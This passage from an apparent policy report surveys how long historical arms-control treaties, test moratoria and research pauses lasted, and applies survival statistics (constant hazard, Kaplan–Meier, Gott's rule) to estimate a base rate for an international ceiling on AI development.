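The treaty was to stay in force until at least 31 December 1936, and any member could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, almost the last day that would allow it to leave at the end of 1936. Time reported that the whole world had long expected it.

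Scharre and Lamberth credit the agreements with 14 years of naval limits. The Washington Naval Treaty was legally in force for 13 years and four months, starting on 17 August 1923. Japan left legally, but this report classifies the ending as a collapse because Japan abandoned the treaty while the other members still wanted limits.

Neither technology nor the balance of power explains Japan's decision well. Japan left the naval treaties to build bigger battleships, even though aircraft were making battleships more vulnerable. The United States had a much larger economy and had not built up to its treaty limits, so in an unrestricted race Japan was likely to end up with less than 60% of the American tonnage.

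Japanese politics had changed more. Many naval officers saw the 1930 treaty as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and the navy then forced out many senior officers who supported the treaties. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* treats the murder of the statesman Korekiyo Takahashi in February 1936 as the end of Japan's cautious leadership, but Japan had given notice that it would end the Washington treaty more than a year before he was killed.

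The members met in London from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan demanded equality and walked out in January. American and British leaders were not very alarmed, because they were sure they could win a naval race, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. They and France signed a new treaty that kept the limit on the size of battleships but dropped the national totals. Its "escalator clause" allowed them to raise the limits if Japan did not join. Japan did not join, and the outbreak of war in 1939 ended the treaty.

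Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaties expired, and Japan started the *Yamato* that November. The *Yamato* weighed over 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. Its designers had begun work in 1934, while Japan was still bound by the 35,000-ton limit. As in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, governments did much of their preparation while the restraint was in force.

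### The limit on missile defences

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972 to stop either side from defending its whole country against nuclear missiles. If one country built such a defence, the other could build more missiles to get through it, and might also fear that its rival could now strike first and survive the retaliation.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed on 3 July 1974 cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the next quarter of a century the United States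 had none of the 100 interceptors it was allowed, so the limit barely restrained it for much of that time.

The negotiators also limited the huge radars that a nationwide defence would need, because these take years to build, longer than any other part, and are easy to see from above. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Some supporters of an AI ceiling want to count chips and data centres because these also take time to build and are hard to hide.

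### The radar in Siberia

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. In January 1984 the United States called the radar "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty, and in February 1985 it called it a violation without qualification. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to demolish it.

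Construction of the radar had begun around the end of the 1970s, so the first known breach came roughly seven years after the treaty took effect. The United States discovered it a few years later. The Soviet Union seems to have broken the treaty mainly to save money. It had a gap in its early-warning coverage, and a legal site in the far north would have meant building on permafrost. The radar never came into operation.

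The ABM Treaty survived because the United States had time to respond. A single unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no nationwide defence, so American officials could spend six years arguing about it. An AI system trained far above a ceiling might be usable as soon as training ended, and other governments might have only weeks to object.

### An argument over future technology

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles that might include lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited both countries from developing, testing or deploying space-based systems. In October 1985 his administration announced a broader reading of the treaty, under which this ban did not cover developing or testing new kinds of technology.

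The administration argued that Article V applied only to interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, because the treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" those components. An agreed statement attached to the treaty dealt separately with systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, and required the two countries to discuss limits on them if anyone created them. The administration took this to mean that each side could develop and test such systems in the meantime.

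Opponents replied that the word "currently" showed the list was illustrative, and that a ban on space-based systems meant little if it did not cover the technologies most likely to work in space. They also pointed to the negotiating record and to what officials had told the Senate in 1972. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who led the Armed Services Committee, studied these records and rejected the broad reading in 1987. Congress then refused to fund tests that were allowed only under that reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

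The dispute shows the risk of defining a limit by today's equipment. A rule that capped the computation used in one training run could lead to similar arguments if companies learned to improve a system after training or to combine many smaller systems.

### The American withdrawal

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the ABM Treaty six months later, on 13 June 2002. The treaty had been in force for 29 years and eight months. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the decision to concern about long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran. They argue that arms control had been easier when only two countries mattered, and that some treaties between the two began to break down because of what other countries were doing.

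All three usual explanations apply here. Interceptors had improved enough to have some chance of stopping a small attack. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could do little to punish the withdrawal. Domestic politics probably determined the timing. President Clinton faced the same missile threats but tried to amend the treaty, and in September 2000 he left the decision on deployment to his successor. Bush had campaigned on building a missile defence, and his party had disliked the treaty for years.

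*Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, an online reference page, records that the United States then broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and said it was no longer bound by an earlier agreement on missiles with several warheads, but the two countries had signed another treaty on nuclear reductions weeks before. No race in missile defences followed. By 2025 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site, but they defended the whole country, which the treaty had prohibited.

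### Two limits on nuclear weapons

On the day they signed the ABM protocol, the two countries also signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They observed this limit from 31 March 1976, although the treaty did not legally take effect until December 1990. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended excesses a year would not count as a violation.

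Measuring the other side's tests was harder. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based on the strength of the tremors. Many seismologists thought its estimates of the explosions' size were too high, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 they agreed on better methods. The limit is still in force, but it restrained actual tests for about 16 years, because Russia and the United States have conducted no known nuclear explosions since the early 1990s.

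New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, allowed Russia and the United States each to deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The original START treaty had allowed 6,000 warheads, and a 2002 treaty had allowed 2,200, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. As with the naval treaties, the count depended on definitions. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

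Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US government report that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. If it did, the first breach of the limits came about 13 years after the treaty took effect and six years after the limits became binding in 2018.

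New START expired on 5 February 2026, after exactly 15 years. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). A week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*).

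Both countries could add warheads quickly because they had kept the missiles and bombers to carry them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load bombers within days or weeks and add warheads to submarines over many months. If both used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely.

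China's growing arsenal and worse relations after the invasion of Ukraine did much to prevent a successor. Trump wants a new agreement to include China, but China has little reason to accept limits when it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps toward new limits.

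### How members could leave

| Treaty | Planned duration | How a member could leave | Legal life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until someone gave notice | Two years' notice, no reason needed | 13 years |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | 29 years |
| 150-kiloton limit | Five years, renewed automatically | By declining renewal, or six months' notice citing "extraordinary events" | Almost 36 years, still in force |
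| New START | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | 15 years |

The ABM Treaty was easier to leave than the Washington naval treaty, yet it lasted more than twice as long. No member could end the Washington treaty before the last day of 1936, although a member at war could suspend most of its obligations. Either party could leave the ABM Treaty at any time on six months' notice if it cited "extraordinary events". That requirement was a weak barrier, because the country that wanted to leave decided for itself whether such events had happened.

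The length of the notice mattered more for how the other parties could respond. Japan's two years' notice gave the other navies time to hold a conference and prepare their own battleships. It also gave Japan time to finish designing the *Yamato* before the limits ended.

How long a treaty lasted also depended on what happened if nobody acted. The ABM Treaty stayed in force until a US president chose to end it and took responsibility for doing so. New START expired because the two governments did not agree on a replacement. They had used its only permitted extension in 2021, and a new treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. An AI ceiling with a fixed term, such as the five years Finke recommends, could lapse in the same way even if most of its members still wanted it.

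## Why some bans ended and others held

Exit clauses explain how a member could leave a treaty, but not why it wanted to. The table below covers thirteen of the restraints described so far, eight that ended and five still in force. It omits New START because it is hard to say whether a treaty that expires on a set date ended by design or collapsed. Durations are rounded to the nearest month, and those of restraints still in force are counted to 1 December 2026.

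| Restraint | Start | End | Legal life | Time to first breach | Type of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months | No known breach | By design |
| Influenza research pause | January 2012 | January 2013 | 1 year | No known breach | By design |
| US virus funding pause | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3 years 2 months | Disputed | By design |
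| Nuclear test moratorium | November 1958 | September 1961 | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 10 months | Collapse |
| Soviet test moratorium | August 1985 | February 1987 | 1 year 7 months | 1 year 7 months | Collapse |
| French testing halt | April 1992 | September 1995 | 3 years 5 months | 3 years 5 months | Collapse |
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | December 1936 | 13 years 4 months | 5 years 3 months | Collapse |
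| ABM Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002 | 29 years 8 months | About 7 years | Collapse |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | Still running | 63 years 2 months | 1 year 3 months | – |
| US testing halt | October 1992 | Still running | 34 years 2 months | No known breach | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention | March 1975 | Still running | 51 years 8 months | Zero | – |
| US federal cloning limits | March 1997 | Still running | 29 years 9 months | No known breach | – |
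| US germline rider | December 2015 | Still running | 10 years 11 months | No known breach | – |

Some entries depend on judgement. The 1958 moratorium counts as lasting until the Soviet Union resumed testing, although the American pledge had lapsed 20 months earlier. The French halt counts as a collapse because France resumed testing before any permanent ban existed, even though it planned to stop permanently after those tests.

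The three restraints that ended by design had all paused civilian research, while the five that collapsed had all limited weapons. The three collapsed test halts ended with their first breach, since a government that openly tested a bomb was no longer observing the halt. All four treaties survived their first breach. The other members had to decide how to respond, and for years they chose to stay.

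Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, think tolerating treaty violations is often sensible. They point out that the Soviet Union also broke SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, yet the two superpowers still negotiated further treaties. A treaty that one side is breaking can also give the other side information it would otherwise lack. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, is more critical. It accepts that overlooking violations may prolong an agreement, but says that doing so betrays the agreement's integrity and can harm American security. Both views imply that how long a treaty stays in force partly reflects how much violation its members will tolerate.

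### Why restraints ended

The research pauses ended because new rules replaced them. The Asilomar statement replaced the 1974 pause, and new government review procedures allowed the 2012 and 2014 pauses to end. The 1958 moratorium was also supposed to last until negotiators wrote a replacement, but they never finished. The negotiators in Geneva needed rival governments to agree on inspectors, while the scientists at Asilomar had to agree among themselves on how to contain bacteria.

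Finke rates several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI, and gives progress in preparedness, which includes safety research, a high mark for accuracy and a low one for precedent. The low mark is fair for the treaties Finke surveys, but the research pauses are a small-scale precedent.

Fear that a rival would gain an advantage has ended some halts to nuclear testing. The clearest example is the Soviet moratorium of 1985, during which the United States kept testing. The same fear led the United States to resume testing in 1961. Today it helps preserve the American halt, because the experts Losey interviewed expect other countries to gain the most if everyone tests again.

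Progress by a party outside the ABM Treaty contributed to the treaty's end. Finke quotes President Bush's complaint that it hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a similar problem. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but did not bind China. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Russia began to complain about this in 2007. In 2012 it emerged that Russia had tested prohibited missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

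Yet the 1963 test ban treaty survived years of French and Chinese tests in the atmosphere, and the American testing halt survived tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. These restraints may have lasted because breaking them would not have protected anyone from the countries that were testing. An American test in the atmosphere would not have stopped a Chinese bomb, whereas a missile defence might stop a North Korean missile. Governments might well see a more capable AI as a defence against the AI of a country outside the agreement, in which case a ceiling would be more fragile than the limits on testing were.

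Shifts in the balance of power have helped end some bans and helped others last. Russia's weakness after the Soviet collapse made it safer for the United States to leave the ABM Treaty, but it also reduced the need for new American warheads, which helped the testing halt last. New START was weakened by the growth of China's arsenal, which its two members could not reverse by themselves. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that an American official's two priorities for future talks were to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the tactical ones that New START had left out and of which Russia has more than the United States, and to address China's buildup.

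The Washington treaty fits this explanation less well, because Japan's politics had changed more than its relative power. Domestic politics also affected when other restraints ended. Jacques Chirac announced new French tests within a month of taking office, and Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty within a year. But political upheaval can also help create agreements. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that when a rival's politics change, a government that was sure the rival would cheat may become less sure, and may then risk a deal if it includes close monitoring. In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty was signed, American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The next change of leadership can undo such a deal, and a ten-year ceiling on AI would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

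### Why restraints held

Several long-lasting restraints left people another way to get most of what they wanted. After 1963, weapons designers could test underground, and later they could use computer models. Stem cell researchers could use reprogrammed cells, and most couples who carry a harmful gene can test their embryos.

France resumed nuclear testing partly because the computer simulation meant to replace the tests was not ready. But having a substitute ready does not guarantee that a ban will hold. The Washington Naval Treaty left navies free to build cruisers, and they built many, but Japan still wanted bigger battleships.

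Other restraints held because few people wanted the forbidden thing. The United States and Britain had already given up biological weapons when the convention took effect, and hardly anyone has sought a cloned child. The ABM Treaty is better evidence, because the value of missile defence changed while the treaty's main limits stayed the same. For years the United States did without even the interceptors it was allowed, then left the treaty once better ones were possible. The germline rider may be approaching a similar point, now that companies are raising money to edit embryos.

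### Military value and horror

Scharre and Lamberth combine many of these causes by arguing that governments want to control a weapon when its perceived horribleness outweighs its military value. "Horribleness" includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting a political order or military balance. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones but also far more useful, so governments have kept them while mostly giving up poison gas.

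Restraint must be feasible as well as wanted. It requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is not. Governments must be able to keep to that line and to see whether others do, and the fewer countries that have to agree, the better. Rules for submarines failed because governments could not keep to them. The rules required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which exposed the submarine to ramming and gunfire. Germany began both world wars trying to follow such rules and soon stopped.

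The account explains the ABM Treaty well, since the treaty held while only two countries mattered. It also fits the Biological Weapons Convention in most countries, where the weapons had little military value and people had abhorred poison since ancient times. It fits the limits on cloning too, if we consider scientific or commercial value instead of military value, since revulsion was strong and demand was weak.

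The first two nuclear test restraints are a poor fit for Scharre and Lamberth's finding that complete bans usually work better than rules with exceptions, because everyone understands them. The 1958 moratorium stopped all nuclear tests and needed only three countries, but it lasted less than three years. The 1963 treaty let the same countries test underground, which led to disputes about leaking debris, yet it is now in its 64th year. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that complicated rules may work better in peacetime than in war, and much of their evidence for simple bans comes from wartime. The exception for underground tests seems to be what made the 1963 treaty tolerable to weapons designers.

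Expanding bullets are another awkward case in Scharre and Lamberth's own catalogue. Governments banned them from war in 1899, and armies have mostly obeyed. Yet police forces prefer them because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. A useful weapon that police may fire at civilians should have been hard to ban. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the 1868 ban on exploding bullets helped this one.

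Some countries also value a banned technology more than others do. Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons and Nixon did not. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is reasonable if the aim is to reduce the number of countries with such weapons. But the time to a ban's first breach depends on the member that most values what it forbids.

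Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. The table doesn't show whether turning a voluntary pause into law would have made it last. Six of the thirteen restraints ended within four years, and none of them was a treaty or a statute, whereas the seven that lasted longer include four treaties and a spending law. This difference may not be due to legal status, because most of the short restraints were meant to be temporary, and governments tend to write treaties for restraints they expect to keep wanting.

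Lamberth and Scharre think reciprocity, the fear that a rival will respond in kind, matters more. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the later journal version of their account, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. The Soviet halt of 1985 was unilateral and lasted 19 months. The American decision to give up biological weapons was also unilateral, but it held even after the Soviet programme was discovered.

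### Does verification make a restraint last?

The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force after more than half a century without inspectors, while New START, which provided for inspections and regular data exchanges, lapsed after 15 years. These two cases do not show that verification is useless.

Unlike the convention, New START had a fixed end date. Its inspections stopped well before the treaty ended. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two sides paused them during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. After Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and as far as outsiders could tell, they did, at least roughly. The limits therefore lasted for years without inspections and ended for other reasons.

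The two treaties are also a poor match. Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that governments accept intrusive monitoring mainly when they think the other side may well cheat. If they expect it to comply, they settle for written reports or no monitoring. If so, inspected treaties tend to be the ones that were more likely to be broken from the start, and a higher failure rate among them would not show that inspections cause failure.

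Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model to show how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose a country is tempted to arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that its effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be what the country gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and *S* the total benefit of the deal, which can be used to reward its compliance. Success reveals the cheating too, so the country risks losing the reward either way. Leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of future benefits, a deal can hold if

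[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G*.

The faster a country can arm in secret, the better the monitoring has to be. In an invented case where monitors catch half of all unfinished efforts, the deal can withstand a temptation *G* of up to 5.5 times *S* if an effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, but only 1.5 times *S* if that chance is 50%.

But better monitoring can also reveal things the inspected country needs to hide, such as weak points in its defences. A country will reject a deal that requires more openness than it can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for limits on armies and air forces, because they might have exposed British weaknesses. Limits on battleships were possible because spies could watch the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that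 each side could monitor from outside.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper on the race to superintelligence, concludes that arms control is most likely to succeed when a technology is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and is not widely integrated with other activities. Biological weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology, and governments could agree to ban them only by leaving out inspections.

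Verification has had a clearer effect on how quickly members discovered a breach. The United States took four days to announce the Soviet leak of 1965 and a few years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but more than 14 years to learn the scale of the Soviet biological programme. All three treaties continued after the discovery, so faster detection did not decide how long they lasted. It gave the other side more time to respond.

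A right to inspect can also go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

Slow detection of cheating could shorten an AI agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two countries during which computing power keeps growing. In the model, a country that cheats needs less and less time to pull ahead, so monitoring has to keep improving. In an illustrative example, the countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

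## From the record to a base rate in years

Of the thirteen restraints above, the eight that have ended lasted just under seven years on average. Counting the five still in force as if they ended today raises the average to about 19 years. Both averages are probably too low, so a usable base rate has to include the restraints still in force without guessing when they will end.

### A constant hazard rate

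The simplest method assumes that every restraint has the same chance of ending each year, whatever its age. This chance is the hazard rate, λ. Its estimate is the number of endings divided by the combined years that all the restraints have been in force. A restraint still in force adds years to the total but no ending.

By 1 December 2026 the eight finished restraints had been in force for 667 months altogether and the five running ones for 2,276. The total is 2,943 months, or 245.25 years, so

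λ = 8 ÷ 245.25 = 0.0326, or about 3.3% a year.

If the hazard stays constant, the share of restraints still in force after *t* years is

S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*),

where e is about 2.718. This gives 72% after ten years. The share falls to half after ln 2 ÷ λ = 0.693 ÷ 0.0326, or about 21 years.

The constant rate that gives a median of 21 years fits the record badly. If every restraint had a 3.3% chance of ending each year, we would expect 13 × (1 − e^(−4λ)) = 1.6 endings in the first four years, but there were six. The probability of six or more of the thirteen ending that early would be less than 1 in 300.

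The 3.3% rate is an average that fits neither the restraints' first four years nor the years after. In their first four years, the thirteen restraints were in force for a combined 40.6 years and six of them ended, a rate of about 15% a year. The seven survivors were in force for another 204.7 years combined and only two of them ended, a rate of about 1% a year.

### Why older bans look safer

The hazard rate can fall even if bans do not grow stronger with age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the rate falls when a group mixes fragile members with robust ones, even if no member changes. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted.

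Suppose there are 100 bans. Fifty are fragile and have a 50% chance of ending each year, while the other fifty have a 1% chance. About 25% of the bans end in the first year. By the start of the fifth year, only about three fragile bans remain, and the rate for the whole group has dropped to 4%. By the tenth year it is close to 1%. The rate falls because most of the fragile bans have ended, even though each ban's own chance of ending stays the same.

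The same arithmetic applies to one ban whose hazard rate nobody knows. Ord supposes that the rate could equally well be anything from zero to some maximum *K*. Averaging over all those possibilities gives

S(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*)) ÷ (*Kt*),

which soon becomes almost the same as 1 ÷ (*Kt*). On that curve, a ban that has lasted *t* years has an even chance of lasting another *t*. Each year it survives is evidence that its rate was low all along.

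Some bans may grow stronger over time. For example, weapons laboratories learned to do without nuclear tests. Thirteen restraints are too few to tell whether bans strengthen in this way or the fragile ones just end early. The difference has little effect on the forecast for a new ban, because its risk of ending is highest in the first few years under either explanation.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

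The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method in 1958 that makes no assumption about the shape of the hazard. It orders the restraints by length. For each age at which a restraint ended, it calculates what share of the restraints that reached that age lasted beyond it, then multiplies those shares together. A restraint still in force counts among those at risk up to its present age, then leaves the calculation without lowering the result.

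The shortest of the thirteen restraints was the recombinant DNA pause, which ended after seven months. That leaves an estimated 12/13, or 92%, lasting longer than seven months. Five more ended within three years and five months of starting, which lowers the estimate to 7/13, or 54%, at that age.

Nothing then happens for almost ten years. The American rider against germline editing leaves the calculation at its present age of 10 years and 11 months. That leaves six restraints at risk when the Washington Naval Treaty ends at 13 years and 4 months, and five get past it:

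7/13 × 5/6 = 45%.

The ABM Treaty ended at 29 years and 8 months, when five were at risk, which gives

7/13 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 36%.

The estimate stays at 36% from there on because none of the thirteen bans has yet ended after more than thirty years. This does not mean that a third of bans last forever.

The median is 13 years and 4 months, the age at which the estimate first falls to half or below. The constant rate gave 21 years. The chance of lasting five years is 54%, compared with 85% under the constant rate. The table below gives the results for all thirteen restraints, followed by several variations.

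| What the estimate measures | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen: still in force | 77% | 54% | 54% | 45% | 13 years 4 months |
| Seven halts: still in force | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 2 years 10 months |
| Six treaties and legal restrictions: still in force | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | Not reached |
| All thirteen: not collapsed | 91% | 72% | 72% | 60% | 29 years 8 months |
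| All thirteen: no known breach | 74% | 54% | 32% | 32% | 5 years 3 months |

### Halts and treaties

The record includes both fragile and robust restraints. Seven of the thirteen were voluntary or temporary halts: the three research pauses, the 1958 moratorium, and the Soviet, French and American halts in nuclear testing. Six of these ended within four years, and the American halt is still running. The remaining six restraints were treaties or legal restrictions, and none ended within ten years.

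If the six short-lived restraints had been distributed at random among the thirteen, the chance that all six would be halts would have been 1 in 245. The treaties and legal restrictions had two endings in a combined 198.5 years. Assuming a constant rate, that is about 1% a year, which implies a median duration of 69 years. With only two endings, the 95% interval for that median runs from 19 years to more than 500.

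The odds of one in 245 somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because someone who has already seen the durations can draw the line where it separates them best. Some restraints could also go on either side of the line. For example, the American testing halt began as a law that suspended tests for nine months, and the limits on federal cloning research rest on a presidential order that any later president could withdraw.

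A more serious objection is that most of the halts were meant to be short. Koremenos (2019) makes a very similar point in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, a reply to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko. Nyarko had used survival analysis to compare American treaties with executive agreements, which a president can make without the Senate's two-thirds vote. He found that treaties stayed longer on the government's official list of agreements in force, and took this as a sign that they were more reliable. Koremenos replies that executive agreements more often have an end date, and that an agreement which expires on schedule has not failed.

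The split is still useful because knowing which kind of restraint governments have adopted makes it easier to predict how long it will last.

### Leaving out planned endings

Supporters of an AI ceiling would welcome its end by design but fear its collapse. The Kaplan–Meier method can estimate the risk of collapse separately. It treats the three research pauses, which ended by design, like restraints still in force. Each pause stays in the calculation until the day it ended, then drops out without lowering the estimated chance of survival.

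This changes the results a good deal. Five collapses in 245.25 years is a rate of 2.0% a year, which implies a median time to collapse of 34 years if the rate is constant. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 72% of restraints get through ten years without collapsing, and its median rises to 29 years and 8 months. Dropping the research pauses gives nearly the same ten-year figure, 70%.

Setting aside the planned endings raises the median for the halts much less, from two years and ten months to three years and five months, because three of the four halts in nuclear testing collapsed within that time.

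The calculation assumes that a research pause, had it continued, would have faced the same risk of ending as the restraints that did continue. This probably overestimates how long the pauses would have lasted, since the scientists of 1974 became impatient within months. People would become similarly impatient with a ceiling that depended on finding a solution whenever the solution was late.

### Timing the first breach

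Seven of the thirteen restraints have a known breach. The other six have no known breach, so the calculation counts them as unbroken until they ended or, if they are still in force, until today.

The thirteen bans and moratoria ran for a combined 100.9 years, counting each until its first breach or the end of the record. Seven were breached in that time, a rate of 6.9% a year. If that rate were constant, the median time to a first breach would be ten years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives a shorter median of five years and three months, and a 32% chance of lasting ten years without a known breach.

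These figures depend on one disputed case. If the EcoHealth project in Wuhan breached the American funding pause, as critics argue, the median falls to three years and five months and the ten-year figure to 28%. The figures are also probably too optimistic, because some breaches stay secret.

Treaties look much less secure by this measure. The four treaties among the thirteen all lasted more than 13 years, but each was breached within about seven. The two legal restrictions with no known breach, on cloning research and germline editing, are both domestic American rules that hardly anyone had a strong reason to break until recently. The halts did slightly better on breaches than the treaties, partly because several ended before anyone had much time to break them.

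### What thirteen cases can support

The estimates are very uncertain because there are so few cases. For all thirteen restraints, the estimated chance of remaining in force for ten years is 54%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 81%. The interval for the chance of lasting ten years without a known breach is about 8% to 60%. The interval for the median legal life starts at 19 months and has no upper limit.

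The median of 13 years 4 months is especially fragile. None of the thirteen restraints ended between 3 years 5 months and 13 years 4 months, and throughout that gap the estimated share still in force is just above one half. Adding the Cambridge city council's moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which lasted about six months and is not among the thirteen, would leave exactly seven of fourteen restraints in force after 3 years 5 months. The median, as usually read, would then fall to 3 years 5 months.

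Adding more cases can push the median back up. Five other restraints described earlier have reasonably clear dates:

- Australia's ban on research cloning, which lasted four years and five months
- New START, which lasted 15 years
- the NIH committee's refusal to consider germline proposals, which lasted 34 years
- the Oviedo Convention's article on germline changes, in force for 27 years
- the Council of Europe's protocol on cloning, in force for almost 26 years.

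With these and the Cambridge moratorium, there are nineteen restraints, and their median duration is 15 years. The share still in force after ten years is 58%, close to the original 54%. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to the share that lasts a given number of years than to the median.

The cases are also less independent than these calculations assume. Five of the thirteen concern nuclear explosions and involved mostly the same governments. Both 1992 halts followed the end of the Cold War. Americans took part in eleven of the thirteen cases. If thirteen related cases provide only as much information as eight unrelated ones, an observed share of about one half is consistent with a true share anywhere from 16% to 84%.

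All the long-lived restraints still in force also began after 1945, and none has been through a war between great powers. Such a war ended the last naval limits in 1939, and another might end several of today's restraints within months of one another. The average rate doesn't account for this possibility.

### Gott's rule

A much quicker way to estimate how long something will last uses only its present age. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. As Gott (1997) explains in *A grim reckoning*, nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it fell at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three times as much remained. If it fell at the end, three quarters had passed and a third as much remained.

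A ban of age *t* therefore has a 50% chance of lasting between *t*/3 and 3*t* more. For the Wall, this meant between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. Under the rule, the chance that something will last for at least another *Y* times its present age is 1 ÷ (1 + *Y*).

The 50% range is another 3.6 to 33 years for the germline rider and another 21 to 190 years for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Gott also uses a 95% range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age, which would give the rider between three months and 426 more years.

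The physicist Carlton Caves thinks people trust the rule too much. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that a randomly timed visitor who does not know something's age is equally likely to arrive at any point in its life. But once the visitor learns the age, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. If everyone knows that a play will run for exactly 100 nights, someone who goes on the 90th should expect ten more, regardless of the rule. Caves would use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

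New START had an obvious time scale because its text set an expiry date. On 5 January 2026, a month before it expired, the treaty was almost 15 years old, and Gott's rule would have given it a 50% chance of lasting another 5 to 45 years.

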